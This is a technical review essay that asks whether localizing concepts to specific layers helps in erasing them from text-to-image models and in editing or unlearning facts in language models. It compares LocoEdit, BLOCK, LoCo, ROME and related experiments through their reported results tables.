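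The prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced a Van Gogh after the erasure. After an edit that mapped the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. Basu and colleagues expect that erasing related phrases along with the name would help. They also acknowledge that the denoiser can still draw the concept, so an optimized prompt might bring it back, and anyone with the weights could fine-tune the text encoder to restore the name.

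Other erasers share this weakness. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested 11 erasers, including LocoEdit, on 18 concepts. They asked a language model for prompts that suggest the target without naming it, and kept those that made the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw it. Almost all the erasers preserved unrelated content well when the target was an object, but many let the target return under these prompts. When a prompt did name the target, many also failed to draw the rest of what it asked for. The overall score is the geometric mean of four scores, so an eraser that fails one test badly gets a low overall score even if it does well on the others.

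### Switching off neurons

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues looked for smaller targets within the located layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They call each entry of a key or value vector a neuron, and these layers have 1,280. For each of six artists, they took a set of prompts with the artist's name and the same prompts without it. They computed the keys and values at the last token of the subject and used a z-score to measure how much each neuron's activation differed between the two sets. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero during generation.

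Dropping 50 neurons, about 4% of the total, visibly weakened the style, and dropping 100 weakened it further, but image quality fell as the number rose. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the dropped neurons also carry information about other visual attributes. Their ranking does not account for those other roles, and neither does ranking layers by importance alone.

The experiment shows that a style depends heavily on a small share of the neurons in the layers that process its name. A permanent eraser would zero the same neurons for every prompt, including prompts that mention no artist, but the tests covered only prompts for the six artists.

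### Why the search fails under joint attention

LocoGen's search works only if every layer receives the same text vectors. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, each block updates the text vectors, so the experimenter can't simply give a later block the encoder's vectors for "a painting".

The closed-form edit is also harder. Because the text tokens also attend to the image, the vector for "Gogh" in a given block depends on the picture and the denoising step, so there is no longer a single $k$ to map to a single $v$. Fan and colleagues report that older erasers designed for cross-attention, including ESD and UCE, only partly remove the target from FLUX, leaving a "concept residue".

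The two-run prompt swap of Zarei and colleagues shows that a search for a particular concept is still possible. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) instead used zero-ablation to build a version of LocoEdit for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which they compared with their own eraser. For 100 random captions from MS-COCO, they set the key and value projections in three consecutive attention layers to zero and measured how far the CLIP score fell. They moved this window through the whole network and selected the three layers with the largest average drop, which were layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX.

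This procedure finds layers that matter for following captions in general. It never compares a prompt that names the target with one that doesn't, so the adapted LocoEdit edits the same three layers whether the target is Van Gogh, cats or nudity. This fixed choice is risky because the layers matter for every caption, so editing them could do widespread damage. The search runs once per model, taking five minutes in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and nearly seven in FLUX, and each erasure then takes half a second.

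### How the adapted eraser scored

Kumar and colleagues erased 10 styles and 20 kinds of object, then asked a vision-language model, LLaVA, to classify the resulting pictures. They compared LocoEdit with their own method, BLOCK, and with UCE applied to all layers. They also tested two sizes of Infinity, a generator that builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. The table shows how often LLaVA did not recognize the target in pictures whose prompts asked for it. The "no edit" column is calculated from LLaVA's accuracy on the original models' pictures.

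| Model and target | No edit | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, styles | 37.9% | 41.5% | 61.8% | 69.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 5.7% | 37.9% | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| FLUX, styles | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% | 88.6% |
| FLUX, objects | 4.7% | 35.8% | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| Infinity-2B, styles | 61.2% | 81.3% | 68.6% | 86.8% |
| Infinity-2B, objects | 4.4% | 85.7% | 72.5% | 91.2% |
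| Infinity-8B, styles | 36.8% | 80.1% | 76.8% | 85.4% |
| Infinity-8B, objects | 3.6% | 88.7% | 75.4% | 90.2% |

The other columns need to be compared with the first, which shows the results without any edit. FLUX draws these styles so poorly that LLaVA missed them 68.2% of the time before any edit, so LocoEdit's 66.5% isn't evidence of erasure. In both joint-attention models, the adapted LocoEdit had practically no effect on style. It removed some objects, though far fewer than UCE did. It also cut the number of nudity detections in FLUX from 605 to 335, while UCE cut it to 173.

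The results look similar under Ring-A-Bell, an attack that uses optimized prompts. It recovered suppressed content in 58.1% of attempts on the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 57.4% on the version edited with LocoEdit. In Infinity-8B, LocoEdit reduced the rate from 56.3% to 22.6%.

LocoEdit's poor choice of layers can't fully explain its failure on styles in FLUX, because UCE edits every layer and also had no effect on them. The closed-form approach itself seems to fail there. For objects, UCE's closed-form edits can work under joint attention, so LocoEdit's weak results are more likely due to the three layers it edits. These results don't test concept-specific localization, because the adapted version of LocoEdit didn't use any.

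Infinity is a better test of LocoEdit as its designers intended it, because Infinity's text vectors stay fixed throughout generation, as in a U-Net. Kumar and colleagues changed the search only for the other two models. In Infinity, LocoEdit removed more than UCE in all four comparisons. When the target was an object, other objects survived about equally well under both methods, even though LocoEdit has no terms to protect other concepts. In Infinity-2B, LLaVA recognized 68.1% of them after LocoEdit and 69.3% after UCE. When the target was a style, LocoEdit did more damage to objects than UCE did, despite editing fewer layers. LLaVA recognized 62.5% of them in Infinity-2B after LocoEdit, compared with 74.3% after UCE and 95.6% in the original model.

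LocoEdit also performs poorly on a series of erasure requests. When Kumar and colleagues erased ten objects one after another, its combined score for removal and preservation fell by more than 30 points in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B. Judging by the formula, this is probably because each edit starts from the weights left by the previous edit and shifts every vector that overlaps with the new target, including those that earlier edits had already moved to their anchors. Solving for all the targets together, as DiffQuickFix did with its ten concepts, avoids this, but a developer who receives requests over several months would have to redo the edit from the original weights each time.

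BLOCK had the highest removal rate in seven of the eight rows, and it doesn't search for layers. It always replaces the step that carries the text encoder's output into the generator, because all the text must pass through that step. The replacement is a small network trained to reproduce the original step using features that respond to narrower concepts. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features that are active for the concept's name and redirects them.

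## Do located layers beat a fixed choice?

BLOCK removed more than LocoEdit in every comparison without searching for layers, but it also edits the model differently, so this result doesn't show whether a search is worthwhile. Most comparisons between erasers have this problem because both the method and the layers change. A fair test would vary only the layers and keep the eraser and training budget fixed. Few experiments come close to this, and those on diffusion models omit the most important comparison, an equally large set of layers that stays the same for every concept.

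### What a fair test would compare

Suppose an eraser edits a set of layers $S$. Let $D_S(r)$ be the spillover it causes when the edit is just strong enough to remove the concept from a share $r$ of the pictures. The located layers $L$ beat a fixed set $F$ if

$$D_L(r) < D_F(r)$$

at the levels of removal that a user would accept. A set that can't reach those levels loses outright. Estimating the two curves takes several runs per set, at different edit strengths or with different amounts of training.

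Both sets of blocks also have to be tuned equally. Removing the same style may require a higher learning rate when editing five blocks than when editing 28, so tuning the rate on one set and reusing it on the other favours the set it was tuned on.

There are four natural rivals, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Layers edited instead | What the comparison would establish |
|---|---|
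| All layers | Whether editing fewer layers helps |
| A random set of the same size | Whether the choice of layers matters as well as their number |
| A set of the same size, fixed for all concepts | Whether a new search for each concept is worth the trouble |
| The best set, found by editing every candidate set and testing the result | How far the localization method falls short of the best possible choice |

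"The same size" can mean an equal number of layers or an equal number of weights, and the difference matters. In Li and colleagues' test of CeFlune, random modules removed the target more often when they matched the located set in parameter count than in module count.

Testing every possible set of layers to find the best one usually takes too long. PixArt-α's 28 blocks form 98,280 sets of five. Kumari and colleagues need about five minutes to erase one concept from Stable Diffusion, and at that pace trying every set for a single artist would take most of a year. Trying only the 28 windows of five neighbouring blocks would take less than two and a half hours, which is feasible for most research groups. Zarei and colleagues searched 28 windows in PixArt-α, but they used prompt swaps, which don't change the weights.

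### One edit in twelve encoder layers

DiffQuickFix provides the cleanest comparison of layers within one erasure method. Basu and colleagues applied the same closed-form edit to each of the 12 self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, one at a time. They measured the CLIP score between the new pictures and the original concept, averaged over styles, objects and facts. Only editing the first layer, which causal tracing had identified, lowered the score. Editing any other layer produced pictures much like the unedited model's.

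The layers can be compared directly because each candidate is a single matrix of the same kind, and a closed-form edit has no training budget to equalize. The experiment tested every self-attention layer in the encoder, and the edit worked best at the one that causal tracing had located. The third premise, that the located layer is the most effective place to edit, therefore holds for this eraser.

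Basu and colleagues take the result as evidence that finding the causal layer matters for targeted editing. The result is weaker evidence that the first layer stores what the encoder knows about Van Gogh. DiffQuickFix fits its edit to the last token of the concept's name. An edit halfway up the encoder can redirect "Gogh", but by then the tokens after it already contain information about the style. The later edits would therefore fail even if knowledge about Van Gogh were spread evenly over all 12 layers.

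The agreement between tracing and editing doesn't rule this out, because tracing also restored each layer at a single token. Both experiments therefore favour a layer that acts before the concept has spread to other tokens.

Fitting an edit in, say, the sixth layer to every token from the name onwards could separate the two explanations. If the edit removed Van Gogh, the first layer's advantage would come from timing, whereas a failure would support the idea that the first layer stores the knowledge. However, editing so many tokens could do a lot of damage. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suspect that redirecting all the tokens in DeepFloyd would destroy too much other information.

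Someone who only wants to erase a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 can ignore the difference, since the first layer works either way. The explanation matters for predicting where to edit a different encoder. The first layer worked best for styles, objects and facts, so it is a good fixed choice, and the experiment gives no reason to search again for each concept.

### LocoEdit in every cross-attention layer

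Basu, Rezaei and colleagues state that editing the layers that LocoGen locates works better than editing all the layers. Their evidence is a set of example pictures for objects and facts, some of which came out wrong after the all-layer edit. They give no scores for this comparison and no examples for style. The pictures show that the all-layer edit sometimes fails, but not how often, or whether the local edit fails less often.

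The claim is plausible because if an edit also distorts other words, most layers still receive those words intact after a local edit, but none do after an all-layer edit.

But the all-layer edit may also have been too strong. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues chose the penalty $\lambda$ that gave the best editing results. An edit to 16 layers may need a larger penalty than an edit to two, so a comparison at a single value of $\lambda$ can't separate the effect of location from the effect of strength.

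An experiment with prompt swaps gives a better idea of what the extra layers add. Starting from position 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers widened the window from one layer to nine and measured how well the pictures still matched a prompt for Van Gogh's style. The CLIP score stopped falling once the window was two layers wide. Withholding the artist's name from more layers therefore removed little more of the style, which suggests that editing every layer would also remove little more. Neither the swaps nor the example pictures show whether editing every layer does more damage to other prompts.

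Kumar and colleagues compared LocoEdit with UCE, which edited every layer. We can't tell from this comparison either whether located layers beat a fixed choice, because UCE also differs from LocoEdit in having terms that protect chosen concepts.

### Three fixed sets under one objective

Kumari and colleagues compared fixed choices with each other. They used the same Concept Ablation objective to train three parts of Stable Diffusion separately: the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, the text embedding, and the whole U-Net. The targets were four characters (Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2) and four artists (Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and Greg Rutkowski). For each part, they tracked removal and the effect on related concepts throughout training, which comes close to the curves needed for a fair test.

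Training the text embedding or cross-attention removed the concepts early on. Training cross-attention did slightly more damage to related concepts but was more robust to misspelled names in the prompt. This is probably because a misspelled name splits into different tokens, whose embeddings the training never changed. Cross-attention, however, receives the encoder's output vectors, which may still resemble those for the correct name.

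The best fixed choice therefore depends on what the experimenter tests, and for memorized pictures it was the whole U-Net. The three sets also differ in size, so the experiment can't show whether the differences in results come from the weights' location or their number. But it does show which fixed choices a localized eraser should be compared with. For an artist's style, some good ones train much less than the whole denoiser.

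### Five blocks of PixArt-α

Zarei and colleagues tested localized erasure on the 30 artists whom PixArt-α imitates best, as measured by CSD. They used the Concept Ablation setup, with "a painting" as the anchor. For each artist, they fine-tuned either the five blocks with the highest attention contribution or all 28.

Zarei and colleagues measured removal by the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the artist's style, and by how often a picture was closer to "a painting" than to the style. They also checked other styles and computed FID on 10,000 everyday captions. After 200 training steps, the two versions had removed the target styles about equally well. The five-block version preserved the other styles better, stayed closer to the anchor and had a better FID. It also trained 15 to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

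Removal was about equal, so the lower spillover is not just the result of a weaker edit. This is good evidence that training five blocks can be better than training all of them. But Zarei and colleagues compare the located blocks only with the full model, not with five random blocks or the same five blocks for every artist, so it is still unclear whether the choice of blocks matters.

The gain could come simply from training fewer weights. Fine-tuning a whole transformer on a narrow task can make it drift from its original behaviour in many ways, and freezing any 23 of the 28 blocks rules out most of them. The savings in time and memory come from computing and storing fewer gradients, so any five blocks at similar depths would save about as much.

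A personalization experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. Personalization teaches the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs. Zarei and colleagues located the nine blocks most involved in drawing dogs and trained only those. This beat full fine-tuning on every measure, including how well the model could still draw other breeds. Choosing the blocks by localization may have helped, but training a whole network on a few photographs often leads to overfitting, and restricting the training in almost any way would reduce that.

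In the prompt-swapping tests, some styles, including Picasso's and Van Gogh's, took more than five blocks to remove. If fine-tuning only five blocks removes such a style completely, those blocks must also counteract what the other 23 still add. The blocks that can do this need not be the ones where the artist's name originally contributed most, so there is less reason to expect the top-ranked five to work better than five others. The published results are averages over all 30 artists, so they don't show whether the styles spread across more than five blocks were completely removed.

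Other experiments suggest that location matters. In CeFlune, located modules clearly beat random ones, and when Staniszewski and colleagues trained SDXL to spell, the three located layers beat other sets of three. Five random blocks in PixArt-α would therefore probably do worse than the five located ones. A sensible fixed set is harder to beat, especially in PixArt-α, where certain blocks rank near the top for many concepts.

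### When the layer alone is too coarse

Visual autoregressive models such as Infinity produce a picture as a series of grids, called scales, from coarse to fine. They predict each scale all at once from the prompt and the coarser scales. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted attention contribution to this design. Their method, LoCo, scores every combination of layer, scale and position in the grid, and selects the top 5%. They then use LoRA to fine-tune the model only at those sites.

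They also tested the method with only some of this information. The table shows the results for erasing nudity from Infinity-8B. The first column counts nudity detections in images generated from 4,703 prompts. FID and CLIP score are measured on everyday captions, and lower FID and higher CLIP scores are better.

| Part of the model trained | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
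| None (original model) | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 | – |
| Whole model | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 | 35 |
| Located layers | 96 | 33.21 | 28.16 | 10 |
| Located scales | 159 | 48.24 | 26.85 | 12 |
| Located layers and scales | 87 | 31.87 | 30.04 | 8 |
| Located layers, scales and positions | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 | 6 |

Choosing by layer alone removed less and caused more spillover than training the whole model. Its only advantages were faster training and lower memory use (48 GB against 65 GB). Of the methods here, it is the closest counterpart to an eraser that edits the located layers of a diffusion model. The full method did better than whole-model training on every measure, but it relied on scales and positions as well as layers.

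The comparison with the whole model may not be entirely fair. The three quality figures in the whole-model row are identical to those Jiang, Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for S-VARE, an earlier eraser. If the row is S-VARE's result, the training objectives may differ as well as the parts of the model being edited, because LoCo adds a loss that preserves ten unrelated concepts. The rows for layers, scales and positions don't have this problem.

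The researchers also varied the share of sites they trained, which gives a rough curve of spillover against removal.

| Share of sites trained | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 118 | 29.42 | 31.38 |
| 3% | 88 | 29.68 | 31.24 |
| 5% | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |
| 10% | 59 | 32.14 | 29.88 |

Whole-model training left 82 detections, between the counts in the 3% and 5% rows. At that level of removal, the localized version would have an FID of about 29.8, compared with 30.14 for the whole model. If the objectives match, this is a small advantage for localization. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% removed more nudity but raised FID far more than any smaller step did.

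Unlike Zarei and colleagues, Jiang, Liu and colleagues also tested a random set of sites of equal size. They used 500 prompts from their own dataset, LoCoBench, and measured CLIP similarity to the target and to the background. In Infinity, intervening on the top 5% of sites lowered the target score from 0.284 to 0.185 and left the background score almost unchanged, at 0.311 against 0.312. Intervening on a random 5% lowered the target score only to 0.252 and reduced the background score to 0.264. Intervening on the lowest-ranked 5% barely changed either score.

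Intervening at the located sites removed more of the concept and did less damage, as the third and fourth premises predict. However, it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the intervention was fine-tuning or a prompt swap. If it was a swap, the result supports only the claim that localization finds the sites that control the concept. The random set may also be easy to beat, because fine scales have far more positions than coarse ones. A uniform random draw therefore falls mostly on fine scales, whereas the researchers find 94.7% of the signal they target in the two coarsest scales. A random draw from the same scales as the located sites would be a stricter control.

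Jiang, Liu and colleagues also searched for the best combination of whole layer and scale. The best one they found lowered the target score to 0.182, barely better than LoCo's 0.185. Like the search in PixArt-α, this one covered only a small part of the possible sets, so LoCo came close to the best set they tried, not necessarily the best overall.

Different concepts shared only 4.4% of their located sites on average, counted as a share of all the sites in either set. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the sites, would share about 2.6%. At this resolution, no fixed set of the same size could resemble the located set for most concepts, whereas whole blocks in PixArt-α recur across concepts. The case for a new search for each concept is therefore stronger when the units are finer. Trying to erase nudity at the sites located for Batman would test this directly, but Jiang, Liu and colleagues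 don't report such an experiment.

### A fixed set in multimodal language models

A comparison with a fixed set does exist for multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. Editing these models usually means replacing a wrong or outdated answer. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, May 2026) used three ways of choosing layers with the same editor, a small trained network that turns a gradient into a weight change.

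The fixed choice was the last three layers. The second was a set chosen by causal tracing. The third was a new set for each input. To find it, the researchers read off the probability of the desired answer $y$ before and after each feedforward layer $\ell$, and computed

$$c_\ell = \log P_{\text{after}}^{(\ell)}(y) - \log P_{\text{before}}^{(\ell)}(y)$$

The method edits the layers with the highest scores, the ones that raise the probability most. It considers only the second half of the network and needs one forward pass, whereas tracing needs many.

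The first three columns below give the share of questions that the edited model answered correctly. The last two give the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

| Layers edited | Edited question | Rephrased question | Related question, same picture | Unrelated question, same picture | Unrelated text question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.77% | 93.09% | 70.90% | 19.83% | 96.43% |
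| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.22% | 93.33% | 75.01% | 17.43% | 96.78% |
| Chosen for each input | 96.00% | 91.09% | 76.25% | 19.66% | 95.90% |

Locating the layers helped the new fact carry over to related questions. Tracing added 4.1 points over the fixed choice, and searching separately for each input added another 1.2. The equivalent benefit in erasure would be removing the concept better when a prompt suggests it without naming it, as "Starry Night painting" does for Van Gogh.

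Localization did not reduce spillover. With all three choices of layers, the model changed about four in five of its answers to unrelated questions about the same picture. Choosing layers for each input also lowered accuracy on rephrased questions by two points compared with the fixed set. The results for localization are mixed, and without a comparison to randomly chosen layers, it is unclear whether the last three layers are just a poor place to edit.

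The table may also be mislabeled. Gu and colleagues attribute the figures to the model Gemma3, but the row for the last three layers matches their main results for InternVL3.5 in every column. The figures probably come from InternVL3.5 and so aren't evidence about Gemma3, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

### The missing test for diffusion models

None of the diffusion studies cited here uses the same eraser to compare located layers with an equal-size set fixed for all concepts. Li and colleagues come closest with CeFlune, but the equal-size sets they compare against are random. DiffQuickFix is also compared with equal-size alternatives, but its located layer is the same for every concept.

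The LOCK dataset would make the missing test fairly simple. An experimenter could rank PixArt-α's blocks for several hundred of the dataset's 1,108 artists and use the five blocks that most often rank near the top as the fixed set. For each artist not used to choose that set, they would fine-tune the fixed five, the artist's own top five and several random sets of five, recording removal and spillover at several points in training. If the fixed five did as well as the artist's own, one search per model would be enough. Any advantage of a separate search should be largest for artists whose top five overlap least with the fixed set, so the same data could show which artists need one.

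## The direct test in language models

If the third premise is right and the located layers are the most effective place to edit, the best layer should vary with the concept. For example, if tracing finds Van Gogh mainly in one layer and Monet mainly in another, an edit should work best in the first layer for Van Gogh and in the second for Monet. The comparisons of layers in image generators report averages over many concepts, which hide any such pattern. In language models, researchers have traced several hundred facts, edited each one at several layers, and compared the tracing and editing results fact by fact.

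### ROME and the average fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact in a language model, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. ROME uses a formula to alter the output matrix of one feedforward layer so that the vector for the last token of "Space Needle" retrieves the new city, while what other vectors retrieve changes as little as possible.

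Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by causal tracing, which Basu and colleagues later adapted for Stable Diffusion. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, restoring the activations at the subject's last token had a large average effect around layer 15 across 1,000 facts. When they tried their editing method, ROME, at different layers, the edits generalized best to reworded prompts at layer 18. They took this agreement as evidence that the middle feedforward layers store facts. But the two averages can peak in the same region even if the trace for an individual fact doesn't predict which layer is easiest to edit for that fact.

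### 652 facts in GPT-J

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran the fact-by-fact comparison on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took about a tenth of CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of facts paired with false alternatives, and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

For each fact, they added noise to the subject's name and restored five neighbouring feedforward layers at a time. Let $p_{\text{clean}}$, $p_{\text{noised}}$ and $p_{\text{restored}}$ be the probability of the true answer in the three runs. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovers:

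$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

They then used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one, editing a single layer each time. They tried layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. If $q$ is the probability of the false answer, the success of an edit is the share of the possible increase that it achieves:

$$R = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{1 - q_{\text{before}}}$$

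Both measures equal 0 when there is no effect and 1 when the effect is complete. If the third premise held, facts with a large $T$ at a layer should also have a large $R$ there.

Edits did not work better on facts that causal tracing located at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest traces well outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, yet edits at layer 6 had an average success of 99%.

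Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions that predict an edit's success from the edited layer, the tracing effect or both. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing to the prediction from the layer.

### What the regression can show

The choice of layer is less delicate than the 94.7% figure suggests. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. That layer therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between layers, and the practical advice is mainly to avoid it.

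Because editing success was high everywhere else, there was also little variation for tracing to explain. Only 5.3% of the variance remained after accounting for the layer, and tracing explained about a fiftieth of that remainder. A sceptic could say the experiment was too easy to reveal any benefit from localization.

This objection mostly fails on harder measures. When the same edits were scored on reworded prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. With MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, the layer explained 67.7% of the variance in success on the original prompts, and tracing added 0.1 percentage points. In both cases, tracing explained little of the substantial variance that remained.

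The regression leaves open whether tracing can find a good layer for facts in general. It treats each layer as its own category, so the layer terms account for any advantage that holds across all facts, and the tracing effect can account only for what differs from fact to fact. For erasure, the result is therefore evidence against repeating the search for every concept, but not against searching once per model.

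A weak correlation can also mean that one of the measurements is unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, includes traces for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The strongest layer was 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. A trace that varies this much with wording could fail to predict editing success even if the fact has a definite location. Both explanations have the same consequence for someone choosing a layer to edit, who has only the trace as a guide.

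### Five editing problems

Replacing an answer differs from restoring one, so Hase and colleagues looked for a kind of edit that would match tracing better. They defined five editing problems. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the true answer is Spain.

- Error injection makes the model answer "Sweden". This is the task already described.
- Tracing reversal makes it give whatever answer it produced when the university's name was noised.
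- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain" without specifying a replacement.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain".
- Fact forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even though the university's name is noised.

They tested each problem with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, one that trained a single layer and one that trained five neighbouring layers. The five-layer edits covered the same number of layers as the traces. The table gives the range across the four methods.

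| Editing problem | Variance in success explained by the layer | Points added by the tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 67.7–94.7% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7–75.1% | 0–1.5 |
| Fact erasure | 64.3–92.5% | 0–0.3 |
| Fact amplification | 38.3–90.5% | 0–1.1 |
| Fact forcing | 34.5–69.7% | 0.3–3.2 |

Fact erasure is the task most similar to concept erasure, especially with ESD, which also specifies no replacement. The researchers tested it on the 489 facts to which GPT-J assigned enough probability for there to be something to erase. Knowing where tracing located a fact added at most 0.3 points, and this gain was not statistically significant with ROME and MEMIT.

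For erasure, they also measured spillover, which is how far each edit changed the answers for similar subjects, such as Marseille when the edited fact was about Paris. Neither the layer nor the tracing results were much help in predicting it. The layer explained at most 5% of the variance, and tracing added less than one percentage point.

Only fact forcing showed a clear link, and only with fine-tuning, where tracing added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing. Changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other problems, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the noise is responsible for the link. The task has no practical use because real prompts don't contain this noise. Even in fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing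 to choose the layer.

### How far the negative result extends

Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, with a wider tracing window and with traces taken only at the subject's last token. The conclusion also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where localization should be most useful. For those facts, tracing added 0.2 points to the 92.7% that the layer explained.

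One check tested whether layers were necessary for the answer, which matters more for erasure than whether they were sufficient. The researchers ran the model on clean prompts, set the activations in five layers to zero and measured how much the answer's probability fell. This measure did not predict ROME's success either, so the mismatch isn't due only to tracing's focus on restoration.

They note that the facts were simple relations in short English prompts, that the two models were small by the standards of the time, and that other localization or editing methods might give different results. They still see some use in tracing, because it had pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But tracing didn't show which layer to edit for each fact.

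*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) accepts this conclusion and instead uses the gradients for the old and new answers to select layers. Like SLUG, this method looks for a layer where an edit will work rather than the one where the fact is found.

### Localizing the lookup instead of the answer

The strongest reply to Hase and colleagues is that they tested the wrong kind of localization. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish the layers that look up a fact from the layers that turn it into an answer. When GPT-style models process an athlete's name, early feedforward layers add information about the athlete's sport to the name's vector. Later layers extract the sport and put it in the form the prompt requires. Tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it tends to pick out the later layers. An edit there could stop the model from answering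 one phrasing of the question but leave the fact in the model.

To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers then made the models forget that basketball players play basketball by training only the feedforward layers in each model's range.

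The table compares this with other choices. The first two columns of figures show how often the model still gave the right sport, so lower is better. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Attribution patching is a fast, gradient-based approximation of tracing.

| Parts trained | Original prompt | Multiple-choice prompt | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
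| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All feedforward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

Attribution patching produced an edit that seemed perfect on the original prompt but mostly failed on multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers removed the fact in both tests. It also worked better than training the whole model, but by a smaller margin than over either tracing method.

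Guo and colleagues then tested whether the old facts would return. They edited models to associate a set of athletes with false sports, retrained them on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But edits to the whole model, all the feedforward layers or random parts were also competitive. The result is stronger evidence that causal tracing led to poor edit locations than that the lookup layers were uniquely good.

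Editing random parts is also a weak baseline in the table. It caused little forgetting even on the original prompt, and it was done with the learning rates that worked best for the parts chosen by tracing. A rate tuned for random parts might have caused more forgetting.

Guo and colleagues find one range of layers per model and use it for every athlete, which is the main difficulty for the case for localized erasure. Their results therefore support understanding what a model's layers do before choosing which ones to edit, and they are compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing each fact separately adds nothing.

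### Planting the knowledge first

When editing a located set of weights works no better than editing a random set, the localization method may have missed the right weights, or finding the right weights may not help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated these two possibilities by choosing in advance where a model would store the information they later made it unlearn.

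The researchers began with existing methods. Two models learned 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and then had to forget a tenth of them. Three localization methods each chose 10% of the feedforward layers' value vectors, the rows of the output matrices that supply information. The researchers applied the same unlearning objective to each selection and to a random 10%. To compare the selections fairly, they blended the weights from before and after unlearning in 20 steps, which gave a curve of retention against forgetting for each one. The table shows the area under each curve, where higher is better.

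| Value vectors changed | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection came first in both models, but its lead over WAGLE in Llama was tiny, and WAGLE moved slightly ahead on this measure when the selections shrank to 5%. No method beat random selection by enough to justify a search.

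For the controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues first trained a model only on the material it should keep. They then trained it on the material it would later unlearn, updating just a random 10% of the value vectors, so any knowledge of that material had to come from changes to those vectors. Finally, they made the model unlearn the material either by changing the same vectors, which amounts to perfect localization, or by changing a different random 10%.

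Perfect localization hardly helped. In 16 comparisons across four unlearning objectives, two models and two measures, the true location did better in nine and the random one in seven. No difference was close to statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but it would probably have detected the large one expected from localized unlearning.

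Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct objective, which trained each feedforward layer to match the same layer's output in the model that had never seen the material. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones. They point out that confining knowledge to a tenth of the value vectors is artificial, and that they didn't test attention layers.

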